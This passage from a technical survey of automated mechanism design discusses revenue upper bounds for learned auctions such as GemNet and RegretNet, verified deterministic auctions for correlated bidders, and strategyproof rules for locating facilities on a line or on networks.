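The grid divides the space of values into cells, each with a grid point $w$ at its upper corner. Lifting copies the grid's flow so that a type at some position in one cell sends flow only to the type at the same position in another cell. Because the density is the same everywhere, the copied flow is still conserved. The difference between two such types equals the difference between their corners, so the amount subtracted in the virtual value doesn't change. Only the type's own value is lower:

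$$\Phi_{ij}(v) = \Phi_{ij}^{\text{grid}}(w) - (w_{ij} - v_{ij}).$$

Using these virtual values in the bound gives a limit for continuous values. (The published proof of the continuous result cites a different lift, which spreads flow evenly over the destination cell. This equality fails for that lift, but the same-position lift is enough to prove the result.)

For one item and one buyer with a value uniform on $[0,1]$, a ten-level grid gives an upper bound of 0.30, and lifting reduces it to 0.275. The optimal revenue is 0.25. Doubling the number of levels halves the remaining excess.

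The next table gives the results for two bidders and two uniform items. Jiang and colleagues could not solve the linear program beyond ten levels.

| Levels per value | Exact optimum on the grid | Network's limit on the grid | Lifted limit for continuous values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 1.1861 |
| 4 | 1.2275 | 1.2276 | 1.0422 |
| 8 | 1.0574 | 1.0582 | 0.9597 |
| 10 | 1.0212 | 1.0234 | 0.9437 |
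| 12 | – | 1.0000 | 0.9342 |
| 25 | – | 0.9433 | 0.9117 |
| 50 | – | 0.9082 | 0.8919 |

For other distributions, the density varies from cell to cell and the same-position lift no longer conserves flow. Jiang and colleagues instead spread the flow over each cell in proportion to the density and add a correction:

$$\text{revenue} \;\le\; \text{grid limit} + m\,\Delta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \alpha_i\big].$$

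Here $m$ is the number of items, $\Delta$ is the distance between levels, and $\alpha_i$ is the flow that bidder $i$'s type receives from other types, divided by the probability of the profile. The minimum exit share $\epsilon$ keeps the average of $\alpha_i$ below $1/\epsilon$, so the correction vanishes as the grid becomes finer.

On grids of a practical size, the correction can be larger than the grid limit. In the one-item example with ten levels, the flow that runs down one level at a time has an average $\alpha$ of 4.5, which gives a correction of 0.45, compared with a grid limit of 0.30. With 50 levels, the correction is 0.49. Longer jumps between types would reduce the correction but loosen the grid limit.

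Jiang and colleagues omit the correction in their tests with the density $2(1-v)$, which makes low values more likely. With two bidders and two items, the grid limit is 0.588 and GemNet earns 0.558. With three bidders, the grid limit is 0.760 and GemNet earns 0.733. These grid limits are not certified bounds for continuous values.

### Checks against known optima

Yao (2016), in *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction*, solved the case of two items and $n$ additive bidders when each value is independently $a$ with probability $p$ and otherwise a higher number $b$. Writing $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and zero, the best strategyproof auction earns

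$$2(1-p^n)\,b + p_0\Big[2a - \tfrac{1-p^2}{p^2}(b-a)\Big]_+ + p_1\Big[a - \tfrac{1-p}{2p}(b-a)\Big]_+ + p_2\Big[a - \tfrac{1-p}{p}(b-a)\Big]_+.$$

The first term is the revenue from charging $b$ for each item. The other terms add what the seller can gain when at least one item has no bidder who values it highly. Here $p_0$ is the probability that all values are low, $p_1$ is the probability that exactly one is high, and $p_2$ is the probability that one item has only low values and at least two bidders value the other highly.

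Suppose there are two bidders, $a = 3$ and $p = 0.3$. If $b = 7$, all the brackets are zero, which leaves only the 12.74 from charging 7 for each item. If $b = 5$, the $p_1$ term is positive and the seller should sometimes bundle. When a bidder's rival values both items at 3, she offers that bidder only the pair, for 8. A bidder with one high value then pays 8 instead of 5, and a bidder with two pays 8 instead of 10. The rival has two low values with probability 0.09, so the change adds

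$$2 \cdot 0.09 \cdot (0.42 \cdot 3 - 0.49 \cdot 2) = 0.0504$$

to the 9.10 from separate sales.

Jiang and colleagues' upper bound matched Yao's optimum to four decimals in all seven versions they tried, including 12.7400 for $b = 7$. GemNet earns the same revenue in six of them, so the bound and the auction together establish the optimum to that precision without Yao's formula.

These limits apply only to strategyproof auctions. For two bidders whose values are 1 or 2 with equal probability, Yao found an optimum of 3.125 for strategyproof auctions and 3.1875 for Bayesian incentive compatible ones, a gap of 2 percent. (The two-level grid in the table above uses half these values, so its strategyproof optimum is half of 3.125, or 1.5625.) In Yao's setting, the two optima are equal only when selling the items separately is optimal.

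Jiang and colleagues also tested the lifted limit on one buyer and two uniform items, where the Manelli-Vincent menu earns 0.549. The limit was 0.558 with 50 levels and 0.552 with 200. The types with a positive virtual value for each item formed nearly the same regions as in the optimal menu.

### How close GemNet comes

For two bidders and two items with uniformly distributed values, the certified upper bound on revenue is 0.892. Jiang and colleagues report that GemNet earns 0.876, while Wang and colleagues report 0.878. Either way, GemNet earns at least 98 percent of the optimum. For three bidders and two items, the bound is 1.120 and GemNet earns 1.079, which is at least 96 percent of the optimum.

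Most of the remaining gap may come from the grid. If the limits exceed the optimum in proportion to the distance between levels, as in the one-item example, the limits at 10 and 50 levels suggest an optimum of about 0.879. The same calculation for the single buyer gives 0.550, close to the true 0.549. The 0.879 figure is only an estimate, because each trained network adds its own error and the limit at 25 levels is higher than the pattern predicts.

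The method still needs a grid, which restricts it to small auctions. With three items and 50 levels per item, a bidder has 125,000 types, and the matrix of shares for a single rival type has more than 15 billion entries. No such upper bound exists for three bidders and ten items, where the revenues reported for different networks differ much more.

All the exactly strategyproof auctions for two bidders and two uniform items can be compared with the revenue limit of 0.892. The last column gives each auction's revenue as a share of this limit. Its share of the true optimum is at least as high, because the optimum cannot exceed the limit.

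| Auction | Revenue | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.667 | 75% |
| Best auction that always sells both items | 0.786 | 88% |
| Separate Myerson auctions | 0.833 | 93% |
| Myerson auction for the pair | 0.839 | 94% |
| VVCA found by hill climbing | 0.860 | 96% |
| AMenuNet | 0.863 | 97% |
| Affine maximiser with learned lotteries | 0.868 | 97% |
| Tang and Sandholm's bundling with reserve prices | 0.871 | 98% |
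| GemNet | 0.878 | 98% |

Selling each item in a separate Myerson auction earns most of the possible revenue. Tang and Sandholm's 2012 formula, which has only a few parameters, comes within 0.007 of GemNet's revenue.

### Does RegretNet exceed the limit?

*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), which introduced RegretFormer, reports that it earns a revenue of 0.908 with an average regret of 0.00054. Wang and colleagues give the same two numbers in their row for the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer. Jiang and colleagues mistakenly attribute the 0.908 to RegretNet and conclude that this figure overstates what a strategyproof auction can earn.

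| Network | Revenue | Reported average regret |
|---|---|---|
| RegretNet, original | 0.878 | below 0.001 |
| RegretNet, trained against randomly sampled lies | 0.880 | below 0.001 |
| ALGnet | 0.879 | 0.0006 |
| RegretNet, regret budget 0.1% of revenue | 0.889 | 0.0006 |
| RegretNet, regret budget 0.01% of revenue | 0.825 | 0.00005 |
| RegretFormer, regret budget 0.1% of revenue | 0.908 | 0.0005 |
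| RegretFormer, regret budget 0.01% of revenue | 0.861 | 0.00006 |

The first two rows come from Dütting and colleagues, and the last four from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, where the designer sets the total regret allowed as a share of revenue.

The original RegretNet's reported revenue of 0.878 is below the limit of 0.892, so the limit does not show that this figure is overstated. The retrained version's 0.889 is also below the limit, although no known strategyproof auction earns as much as 0.889. For three bidders and two items, RegretNet's reported revenue is 1.111, again below the limit of 1.120.

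The conclusion does hold for RegretFormer, whose revenue of 0.908 is 0.016 above the limit. When its designers cut the regret budget to a tenth, its revenue fell to 0.861, less than GemNet earns. They also checked whether their regret estimates were too low by testing RegretFormer on the lies that worked best against other networks, and found an average regret of at most 0.00065. Using a stronger search, You and colleagues later found far more regret in a similar RegretFormer.

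The regret needed to exceed the limit can be tiny. Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020), in *Auction learning as a two-player game*, use a result about a single additive buyer: if a mechanism has expected revenue $P$ and expected regret $R$, some exactly strategyproof mechanism earns $(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{R})^2$. The optimum must be at least this large, so

$$R \;\ge\; \big(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{\text{optimum}}\,\big)^2.$$

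Whether this extends to several bidders is a major open problem. If it does, a revenue of 0.908 against a limit of 0.892 implies only that total regret is at least 0.00007, less than a tenth of the regret reported for RegretFormer. The formula also gives a weak guarantee of strategyproof revenue. For the original RegretNet, with a revenue of 0.878 and You and colleagues' estimate of 0.0003 regret per bidder, it would guarantee a strategyproof auction that earns 0.833, the same as separate Myerson auctions.

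## One item and correlated bidders: verifying and repairing a learned rule

With a single item, a program only has to search for the allocation rule, which picks the winner, because the payments follow from it. An allocation rule is monotone if a winner who raises its bid still wins. If losers pay nothing, a deterministic auction is strategyproof and individually rational exactly when its allocation rule is monotone and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

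When bidders' values are independent, a designer can build a network whose allocation is always monotone, but the natural rule to imitate for correlated values is not monotone. Guo and colleagues start from that rule and turn it into an exactly strategyproof auction.

### MyersonNet

Dütting and colleagues built MyersonNet for independent bidders. It passes each bid through a learned function that always rises, and the highest result wins if it is positive. A bidder who raises its bid raises its own score and leaves the others' scores alone, so the auction is strategyproof whatever functions the network learns. Each function combines straight lines with positive slopes $e^{\alpha_{kj}}$:

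$$s_i(b_i) = \min_k \max_j \big(e^{\alpha_{kj}} b_i + \beta_{kj}\big).$$

With enough lines, this form can approximate essentially any rising function. It is also easy to invert, which gives the winner's price directly.

In the experiments, each function had 5 groups of 10 lines, and training used 1,000 value profiles.

| Bidders and values | Second-price auction, no reserve | MyersonNet | Myerson's optimum |
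|---|---|---|---|
| 3, uniform on [0,1] | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 5, bidder $i$ uniform on $[0,i]$ | 2.025 | 2.305 | 2.314 |
| 3, exponential with mean 3 | 2.500 | 2.747 | 2.749 |
| 3, irregular | 2.210 | 2.355 | 2.368 |

The test set also had only 1,000 profiles, so the learned functions are better evidence than the last digit of the revenue. For the uniform and exponential distributions, most of these functions cross zero at nearly the same bid as Myerson's virtual values, which gives the right reserve price. Above zero, they are roughly the virtual values multiplied by a common factor, which does not change who wins. In the irregular case, the optimal function has a flat stretch that MyersonNet could only approximate, because its functions must always rise.

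### How correlation breaks the greedy rule

Myerson's auction is greedy in that, at every profile of reports, it sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value. This works for independent values because a bidder's report does not affect its rivals' virtual values. With correlated values, the seller should compute each bidder's virtual value from the distribution of that bidder's value given the others' reports, so a higher bid can raise a rival's virtual value more than the bidder's own.

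Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 1 or 2, and bidder 2 values it at 4 or 8. A low value for bidder 1 usually goes with a high value for bidder 2. For each type, the table shows the marginal profit, which is the extra expected revenue from selling to that type in addition to all higher types of the same bidder, or zero if this would not increase revenue.

| Values of bidders 1 and 2 | Probability | Marginal profit, bidder 1 | Marginal profit, bidder 2 | Greedy winner |
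|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | Bidder 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Bidder 2 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 3.20 | Bidder 2 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Bidder 2 |

If bidder 1 reports 1, bidder 2's value is probably 8. Charging bidder 2 a price of 8 adds $8 \cdot 0.4 = 3.2$ to expected revenue, while a price of 4 adds $4 \cdot 0.7 = 2.8$. Selling to bidder 2 when bidder 2's value is 4 therefore adds no revenue, so the greedy rule gives the item to bidder 1 in that case. If bidder 1 reports 2, bidder 2's value is probably 4. A price of 4 then adds 1.2 and a price of 8 adds 0.4, so the greedy rule sells to bidder 2.

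So when bidder 2 reports 4, bidder 1 wins with a bid of 1 and loses with a bid of 2. No payments can make this rule strategyproof. Suppose bidder 1 pays $p$ when it reports 1. To keep it honest when its value is 2, the seller would have to pay it at least $2 - p$ for losing. But bidder 1 gets only $1 - p$ from winning when its value is 1, so it would claim a value of 2 instead.

### Marginal profit and the upper bound

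*Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Papadimitriou and Pierrakos, 2010) introduced marginal profit. This concept relies on the fact that a seller can always raise the take-it-or-leave-it offer $o$ that a bidder faces. A higher offer can turn a sale into no sale, but it can never make two bidders win. The seller should therefore replace $o$ with the most profitable price that is at least $o$. Guo and colleagues call this step the revenue fix.

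Let $F$ and $f$ describe bidder $i$'s value given the others' reports. The marginal profit $m_i$ is the function for which

$$\max_{x \ge o}\, x\,(1 - F(x)) = \int_o^1 m_i(x)\,f(x)\,dx, \qquad m_i(x) = -\frac{1}{f(x)}\,\frac{d}{dx}\max_{x' \ge x} x'(1 - F(x')).$$

The left-hand side is the revenue from bidder $i$ after the fix, and the right-hand side adds up marginal profit over the types that accept the original offer. The table's figures also include the probability of each profile, which does not affect which bidder has the higher figure. For a regular distribution, marginal profit equals the virtual value where the virtual value is positive, and zero elsewhere.

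After the revenue fix, a strategyproof auction earns the expected marginal profit of its winners. At most one bidder wins at each profile, so the expected highest marginal profit, which Guo and colleagues call the greedy revenue, is an upper bound on the revenue of any deterministic strategyproof auction. In the example, the greedy revenue is $0.05 + 0.80 + 3.20 + 0.40 = 4.45$. The best strategyproof auction earns 4.40. It never sells to bidder 1, and it offers bidder 2 the item for 8 if bidder 1 reports 1 and for 4 if bidder 1 reports 2.

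### Two bidders are easy and three are hard

Papadimitriou and Pierrakos turned the search for the best auction into the independent-set problem, which Conitzer also used to prove hardness. Each point in the network stands for one bidder winning at one profile, and its weight is that bidder's marginal profit there. A link joins two points if monotonicity would make both bidders win at some profile. In the example, bidder 1 cannot win at values 1 and 4 if bidder 2 wins at 2 and 4. The best auction is the set of points with the greatest total weight in which no two points are linked.

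With two bidders, every link joins a point of bidder 1 to a point of bidder 2. There are fast algorithms for such networks, with running time that grows as the cube of the number of possible profiles. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos proved that with three bidders it is NP-hard even to guarantee revenue within 0.05 percent of the optimum. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kyropoulou raised this figure to about 1.6 percent in *Limitations of deterministic auction design for correlated bidders* (2016).

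Allowing lotteries removes the difficulty, as it does for Conitzer and Sandholm's programs. Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg showed in *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (2010) that a linear program finds the best auction with lotteries when the possible profiles are listed explicitly. A seller who rules out lotteries may lose revenue. Caragiannis and colleagues constructed a case with three bidders in which no deterministic auction earns more than 13/14 of the best lottery auction's revenue.

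The guarantees of fast algorithms for deterministic auctions fall well short of the hardness limit. Amir Ronen's lookahead auction considers selling only to the highest bidder and offers that bidder the best price given the others' bids. It always earns at least half of the optimum, and it happens to find the optimum in the example above. Caragiannis and colleagues cite 62 percent as the best guarantee from later work.

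### Scores that depend on every bid

MyersonNet remains strategyproof when values are correlated, but it can lose a lot of revenue because each bidder's score depends only on that bidder's own bid. Guo and colleagues give an example in which the two bidders' values are $(1, 0)$ or $(0.5, \epsilon)$ with equal probability, where $\epsilon$ is tiny. Bidder 2's report reveals bidder 1's value, so the seller can charge bidder 1 exactly that value and earn 0.75 on average. In MyersonNet, the price for bidder 1 never falls when bidder 2 bids more, so revenue is at most about 0.5.

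*Learning Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Valuation Distributions* (Huo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lets each bidder's score depend on all the bids. Its network makes a bidder's score rise with their own bid and never rise with anyone else's, which keeps the allocation monotone.

Guo and colleagues argue that their example defeats this design too, but they consider only whether bidder 1 outscores bidder 2. Huo and colleagues also score the option of keeping the item, and this score may fall when any bid rises. A higher bid from bidder 2 can then lower the reserve price that bidder 1 faces, as the example requires. Guo and colleagues tested only a version of the design that kept the item when all scores were negative and at no other time. With five bidders, its revenue was 18 percent below the greedy bound, or 3.4 percent below when they used their own training method. Revenue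 from a second-price auction with the best reserve was only 2.4 percent below the bound.

### Imitating a rule that is not strategyproof

Guo and colleagues instead use an ordinary network with no built-in monotonicity. Its inputs are the $n$ bids, and its outputs are $n+1$ scores, one for each bidder and one for leaving the item unsold. The highest score wins. Training draws profiles from the distribution, computes every bidder's marginal profit and adjusts the network to maximise

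$$\sum_i m_i(v)\cdot \text{softmax}_i(v),$$

where $\text{softmax}_i(v)$ is bidder $i$'s share of the item during training. A perfect fit would reproduce the greedy rule, including its violations of monotonicity. But the network has only two hidden layers of 20 units, and it usually learns the broad pattern and misses the small patches where the violations occur.

Marginal profit makes this imitation easier than virtual value would. For one buyer with a value uniform on $[0,1]$, marginal profit is zero below 1/2, so training doesn't favor a reserve of 0.5 over one of 0.37. The revenue fix later raises the lower reserve to 0.5. In the example with four profiles, a network might learn to give the item to bidder 2 every time. The seller would then always earn 4, bidder 2's lowest possible value. The revenue fix raises the price to 8 when bidder 1 reports 1, which produces the optimal auction.

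### Checking all bids and repairing violations

As in the exact checks that Curry, Goldstein and colleagues ran on a modified RegretNet, a mixed integer program describes the network with one on-off variable per unit. For each bidder $i$ and each alternative $j$, which is another bidder or no sale, the solver looks for the worst violation:

$$\max\ b_i' - b_i \quad \text{such that } i \text{ wins at } (b_i, b_{-i}) \text{ and } j \text{ wins at } (b_i', b_{-i}).$$

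If none of these $n^2$ programs finds a positive gap, the allocation is monotone for all real bids, including those that never appeared in training. The check needs no grid, unlike GemNet's price adjustment.

If the solver finds violations, the designer can train again from a new random start or continue training with the violations as counterexamples. In the second case, the training objective includes a heavy penalty whenever a bidder's share of the item falls as its bid rises from $b_i$ to $b_i'$.

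Once the bids are in, another set of programs repairs any remaining violations. It holds the other bids fixed and finds the highest bid at which the network's chosen winner would lose. The winner's price must be at least this high. Suppose a bidder wins with bids between 0.4 and 0.5, loses between 0.5 and 0.6, and wins again above 0.6. The bidder's price becomes 0.6, so the item stays unsold if the bidder bid 0.45. The bidder cannot influence this price because it depends only on the others' bids. The final price is the highest of the network's own price, the repaired price and the price from the revenue fix.

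### Results on 65 distributions

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 65 distributions with two to five bidders. Forty were random and divided each bidder's values into five ranges. Seven came from magic squares, twelve were designed to be difficult, three came from market data and three from simple formulas. The next table shows how far average revenue fell below the greedy bound on the random distributions and, for two bidders, also on the magic squares.

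| Bidders | Guo and colleagues | RegretNet made strategyproof | Second-price with best reserve | Myerson, ignoring correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.78% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The true shortfalls may be smaller, because the optimum can lie below the bound. The revenue and the bound are both averages over random profiles, with an error of about 0.3 percent for a single two-bidder distribution, so the network's revenue sometimes appears to exceed the bound. The first row's averages over 17 distributions are more reliable.

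For two bidders, Guo and colleagues also ran an exact search in the style of Conitzer and Sandholm, with bids rounded down to multiples of 0.01. Rounding does no harm here because the prices are also multiples of 0.01, so a bid reaches a price exactly when the rounded bid does. The exact search finished in seconds, and its average revenue was 0.14 percent below the bound, compared with 0.26 percent for the network. The network is therefore useful mainly with three or more bidders, where the exact search is too slow.

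The magic squares show what correlation is worth to the seller. All rows and columns of a magic square have the same sum, so using its entries as probabilities makes each bidder's value uniform when considered alone. A seller who ignored the correlation would run a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2. The learned auctions earned about 4 percent more on average, and 7 percent more on the three-by-three square.

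For these two-bidder distributions, the first training run always gave a monotone rule. With three to five bidders, at least six out of ten runs did. To find harder cases, Guo and colleagues searched for distributions on which the greedy bound greatly overstates revenue. On one of these, the best auction from 100 runs earned 0.452 without counterexamples or repair and 0.463 with repair, against a bound of 0.468. On the other, it earned 0.435 without them and 0.444 with repair. The second figure must be an overestimate because it exceeds the bound of 0.440. Each repaired auction was scored on only 10,000 profiles, and picking the best of many such scores tends to select one that is too high by chance.

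Repair can also reduce revenue. On one random distribution with five bidders, the best auction that still needed repair after retraining earned 0.655, compared with 0.684 for a run that was monotone from the start.

### Market data and the limits of the method

The market data came from 13 eBay auctions of handheld computers, 5,711 auctions for the right to build Ethereum blocks, and 744 hours of electricity offers in the American PJM market. In each case, Guo and colleagues chose two participants who often appeared together. The learned auctions fell 2.0 percent short of the greedy bound on average, compared with 22 percent for the second-price auction with the best reserve.

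The learned auctions therefore earned about a quarter more than the second-price auction, but these markets could not necessarily raise their revenue by that much. The calculation treats recorded bids as true values, and the electricity offers came from sellers. The auctions were also tested on the same distributions they were designed for. With only 13 eBay auctions, a rule can fit coincidences in the recorded bids that would not recur in new ones.

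The exact checks limit the network's size. A verification program has to represent the network twice, once for each bid, so a network with 40 units needs about 80 on-off variables. The strategyproof version of RegretNet used 100 units, and verifying it for five bidders took between 21 and 100 minutes per auction.

The method also needs the exact joint distribution, because it cannot compute marginal profits without it. The strategyproof RegretNet needs only samples.

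## Mechanisms without payments: locating a facility and matching

Every auction so far has used payments to keep bidders honest. A town choosing a site for a library cannot charge residents according to where they say they live, and few parents would accept a school system that sold places to the highest bidder. Without money, a mechanism can remove the gain from lying only through its choice of outcome. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that only a dictatorship can do this when there are at least three possible outcomes and people may have any preferences over them, but preferences about distance are much more restricted.

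### The median and the mean

Suppose people live along a road that runs from 0 to 1, and the town wants to build one facility on it. Person $i$'s type is their position $x_i$, and everyone wants the facility as near to them as possible. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, because each person has one favourite location and likes locations less the farther they are from it in either direction.

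Suppose three people are at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and the town builds a facility at the mean of their reported locations. Truthful reports put it at 0.4, but each person can bring it closer by exaggerating while the others report truthfully. The person at 0.3 can report 0, which moves the facility to 0.3. The person at 0.1 can also report 0, which moves it to 0.367, and the person at 0.8 can report 1, which moves it to 0.467.

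The median, which is 0.3 here, is strategyproof. If a person to the left of the median reports a different position that is also to the left, the facility doesn't move. If they report a position to the right of the median, the facility can only move further right, away from them. The same argument applies to people on the right, and the person at the median has nothing to gain by misreporting.

With an odd number of people, the median also minimises the total distance. We can pair the leftmost person with the rightmost, the next on the left with the next on the right, and so on, until only the middle person is left. The distances from the facility to the two people in a pair add up to at least the gap between those people, and to exactly that gap if the facility lies between them. The median lies between the two people in every pair, and the middle person's distance to it is zero. In the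 example, the total distance is 0.7 at the median and 0.8 at the mean.

### Moulin's characterisation

In 1980 Hervé Moulin described all the strategyproof rules for this problem that use no lotteries and that build at $x$ whenever everyone reports $x$. As Golowich, Narasimhan and Parkes (2018), in *Deep Learning for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, state his result, these are exactly the rules of the form

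$$f(x) = \min_{S}\ \max\Big\{a_S,\ \max_{i \in S} x_i\Big\},$$

where $S$ ranges over all sets of people and each set has a fixed threshold $a_S$. The empty set has a threshold of 1 and the set of all people has a threshold of 0.

With two people, only the two single-person thresholds remain to be chosen. If both are 1/2, the rule picks the median of the two reports and the fixed point 1/2. The facility goes at 0.3 when the reports are 0.2 and 0.3, and at 0.5 when they are 0.2 and 0.8. If person 1 has a threshold of 0 and person 2 has a threshold of 1, the facility always goes where person 1 wants it.

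A designer can search the class of rules defined by the thresholds, and Moulin's theorem guarantees that this class contains every deterministic rule worth considering. Roberts' theorem does not guarantee the same for affine maximisers in ordinary auctions.

### Percentile rules for several facilities

When there is one facility and the goal is to minimise total distance, building at the median is optimal and strategyproof, so no search is needed. With two or more facilities, each person uses the nearest one, and minimising total distance is no longer strategyproof. Suppose a town builds two facilities for people at 0, 0.4 and 0.9, and when two people share a facility, the town builds it at the position of the one on the left. Pairing the first two people minimises total distance, so the town builds at 0 and 0.9. If the person at 0.4 reports 0.5, pairing the last two minimises total distance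 according to the reports, so the town builds at 0 and 0.5. That person's actual distance to the nearest facility falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

Sui, Boutilier and Sandholm (2013), in *Analysis and Optimization of Multi-dimensional Percentile Mechanisms*, searched a class that avoids this problem. A percentile mechanism sorts the reports and builds each facility at a fixed percentile. With nine people, the percentiles 0.25 and 0.75 put the facilities at the third and seventh reports. The mechanism is strategyproof for any percentiles because each facility has its own strategyproof rule. To gain by lying, a person would have to bring some facility closer than the nearest one would be if they were honest. That facility would then be closer to them than if they had been honest, which its rule prevents.

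To choose the percentiles, Sui and colleagues drew 500 profiles of 101 people from a known distribution and tried the possible values. For two facilities and positions uniform on $[0,10]$, the search gave 0.25 and 0.75, with an average total distance of 123.7, compared with 242.4 for building at the two outermost reports. The difference is expected because facilities near 2.5 and 7.5 leave people about 1.25 away on average, while facilities near the ends leave them about 2.5 away. When the positions came from three unequal clusters, the search gave 0.17 and 0.68.

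The outermost rule has a worst-case advantage. Suppose eight people live at 0 and one lives at 1. The percentiles 0.25 and 0.75 put both facilities at 0, although placing one at each end would reduce the total distance to zero. For two facilities on a line and a given number of people, the outermost rule is the only percentile mechanism that keeps the total distance within a fixed multiple of the minimum, and no percentile mechanism does so for three or more facilities. A designer who knows roughly where people live therefore has good reason to optimise the average.

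The choice of objective matters as much here as in the divorce settlement. When Sui and colleagues minimized the number of people served by the busier of two facilities, the search returned the percentiles 0.49 and 0.50. These put the two facilities side by side in the middle, where each serves half the people, but the second facility hardly shortens anyone's journey.

When locations have several dimensions, the mechanism picks a percentile for each coordinate separately. In tests with two facilities and four dimensions, placements that ignored incentives were only 1.75 to 4.45 percent better on total distance.

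A group can sometimes gain by lying together, although an early version of the work also claimed that none could. For example, if five people at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 report truthfully, the percentiles 0.25 and 0.75 put the facilities at 0.2 and 0.8. If the person at 0.5 instead reports 1 and the person at 1 reports 0, the facilities move to 0 and 0.8. The person at 0 gains, and neither liar loses. Sui and colleagues claim only strategyproofness in the abstract of the published version.

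### Learning location rules

Narasimhan, Agarwal and Parkes (2016), in *Automated Mechanism Design without Money via Machine Learning*, let the designer specify a target rule instead of an objective. The target may be open to manipulation, and the program searches a parameterised class for the strategyproof rule closest to it. The rules resemble classifiers, which assign each input to one of several categories, so the researchers could adapt a standard method for training classifiers. But the method covered only one facility and a particular family of rules.

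Golowich and colleagues searched Moulin's whole class with a network called MoulinNet. The class has a threshold for every set of people, so 20 people require more than a million thresholds. The network therefore computes $a_S$ from a list of who belongs to $S$. Its design ensures that adding people to a set never raises the threshold, and this restriction excludes no rules. It also makes the minimum in Moulin's formula easy to compute. If $i$ is the rightmost member of $S$, adding everyone to the left of $i$ cannot raise either number inside the maximum. For 20 people, the program therefore needs to check only 20 sets: the leftmost person, the two leftmost people, and so on.

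For several facilities, MoulinNet uses one such network for each. The combined rule is strategyproof by the same argument as for percentiles, but it may not be the best available, because no complete characterisation is known. If people's positions are independent, a nearly optimal rule in this class can be learned from a number of samples that grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of people, even though the number of thresholds grows exponentially.

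Golowich and colleagues also adapted RegretNet to settings without money. This version, RegretNet-nm, maps reports directly to locations and is trained with a penalty for regret. The table gives the average distance per person for five people whose positions are uniform on $[0,1]$. The last column gives the minimum distance when incentives are ignored.

| Facilities | Best percentile rule | MoulinNet | RegretNet-nm | Regret of RegretNet-nm | Minimum distance |
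|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.0003 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.0833 | 0.0837 | 0.0833 | 0.0003 | 0.0708 |
| 3 | 0.0335 | 0.0353 | 0.0376 | 0.0009 | 0.0278 |
| 4 | 0.0171 | 0.0188 | 0.0177 | 0.0024 | 0.0083 |

For one facility, both networks nearly always placed it close to the median. For two and three facilities, RegretNet-nm approximately recovered the best percentile rules. Neither network improved on percentile rules in this setting. MoulinNet's class contains every percentile rule, so its small shortfalls come from the network and its training.

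The networks outperformed the best percentile rule when people were weighted unequally. With nine people, three facilities, and two people weighted five times as heavily as the rest, the average weighted distance was 0.056 for the best percentile rule, 0.043 for MoulinNet and 0.041 for RegretNet-nm. A percentile rule treats everyone alike, so it cannot favour the two people with more weight.

Golowich and colleagues describe RegretNet-nm as essentially strategyproof. That fits one or two facilities better than four, where the regret of 0.0024 is about 14 percent of the average distance. In one case with three facilities, a person at 0.06 could report a position between 0.4 and 0.6 and have a facility built at 0.06. The regret estimates are probably more reliable than those for auctions, because each report is a single number and the test used 50 false reports spread over the road.

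### Networks of roads

The median rule does not work on a ring road, because points on a cycle have no order from left to right. Schummer and Vohra showed in 2002 that if everyone lives on a cycle, a deterministic strategyproof rule that can choose any location must always choose the same person's location. That location can be bad for everyone else, so a designer needs lotteries.

Researchers compare these rules by their approximation ratio, the largest possible ratio of expected total distance to the minimum total distance. For three people on a general network, building at the position of a person picked at random has a ratio of 4/3. Reshef Meir's proportional circle distance rule improves this to 5/4 on a cycle. It builds at each person's position with a probability equal to the fraction of the cycle covered by the arc between the other two that does not pass through that person.

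Suppose three people live at 0, 1/4 and 1/2 on a cycle of length 1. The rule places the facility at 1/4 with probability 1/2 and at each of the other two locations with probability 1/4. The total distance is 1/2 if the facility is at 1/4 and 3/4 otherwise, so the expected total is 5/8. This is 5/4 of the minimum, which is the worst ratio for this rule.

*Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (Rogowski and Dziubiński, November 2026) searches a class of mechanisms that includes Meir's rule. Each mechanism mixes simple rules, such as "build where person 1 lives" or "build at this fixed point". The space of possible reports is divided into finitely many pieces, and within each piece the probability of using each simple rule changes linearly with the reports. Mixing dictatorships with fixed probabilities is always strategyproof. But if the probabilities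 depend on the reports, a person can change them by lying, so each mechanism must be checked for strategyproofness.

Linear probabilities make an exact check possible. A person's expected distance is a sum of probabilities multiplied by distances, and both are linear within small enough pieces, so the expected distance is quadratic there. The mechanism is strategyproof if the expected distance after a lie, minus the expected distance after the truth, is never negative. The checker tests whether this holds using finitely many quadratic functions and exact arithmetic. It either certifies the mechanism for all positions on the network or returns a profitable lie. It tests the approximation ratio in the same way.

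To search for mechanisms, Rogowski and Dziubiński use a stricter condition that is easier to handle: a person's expected distance must never fall as the report moves further from the true position along a shortest path. The expected distance is quadratic on each piece, so its slope is linear and is nonnegative throughout a piece if it is nonnegative at the corners. This gives finitely many linear constraints, so they can use a linear program to search for the mechanism with the lowest ratio on a sample of profiles. They then need the exact checker to establish the ratio for all profiles.

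### Certified intervals

A good mechanism gives an upper bound on the best attainable ratio. The designer also wants a lower bound that holds for all strategyproof mechanisms, as in Guo and Conitzer's subfamily method. Rogowski and Dziubiński first restrict people and facilities to a finite set of points, and get a lower bound for this finite problem from the dual of a linear program like Conitzer and Sandholm's.

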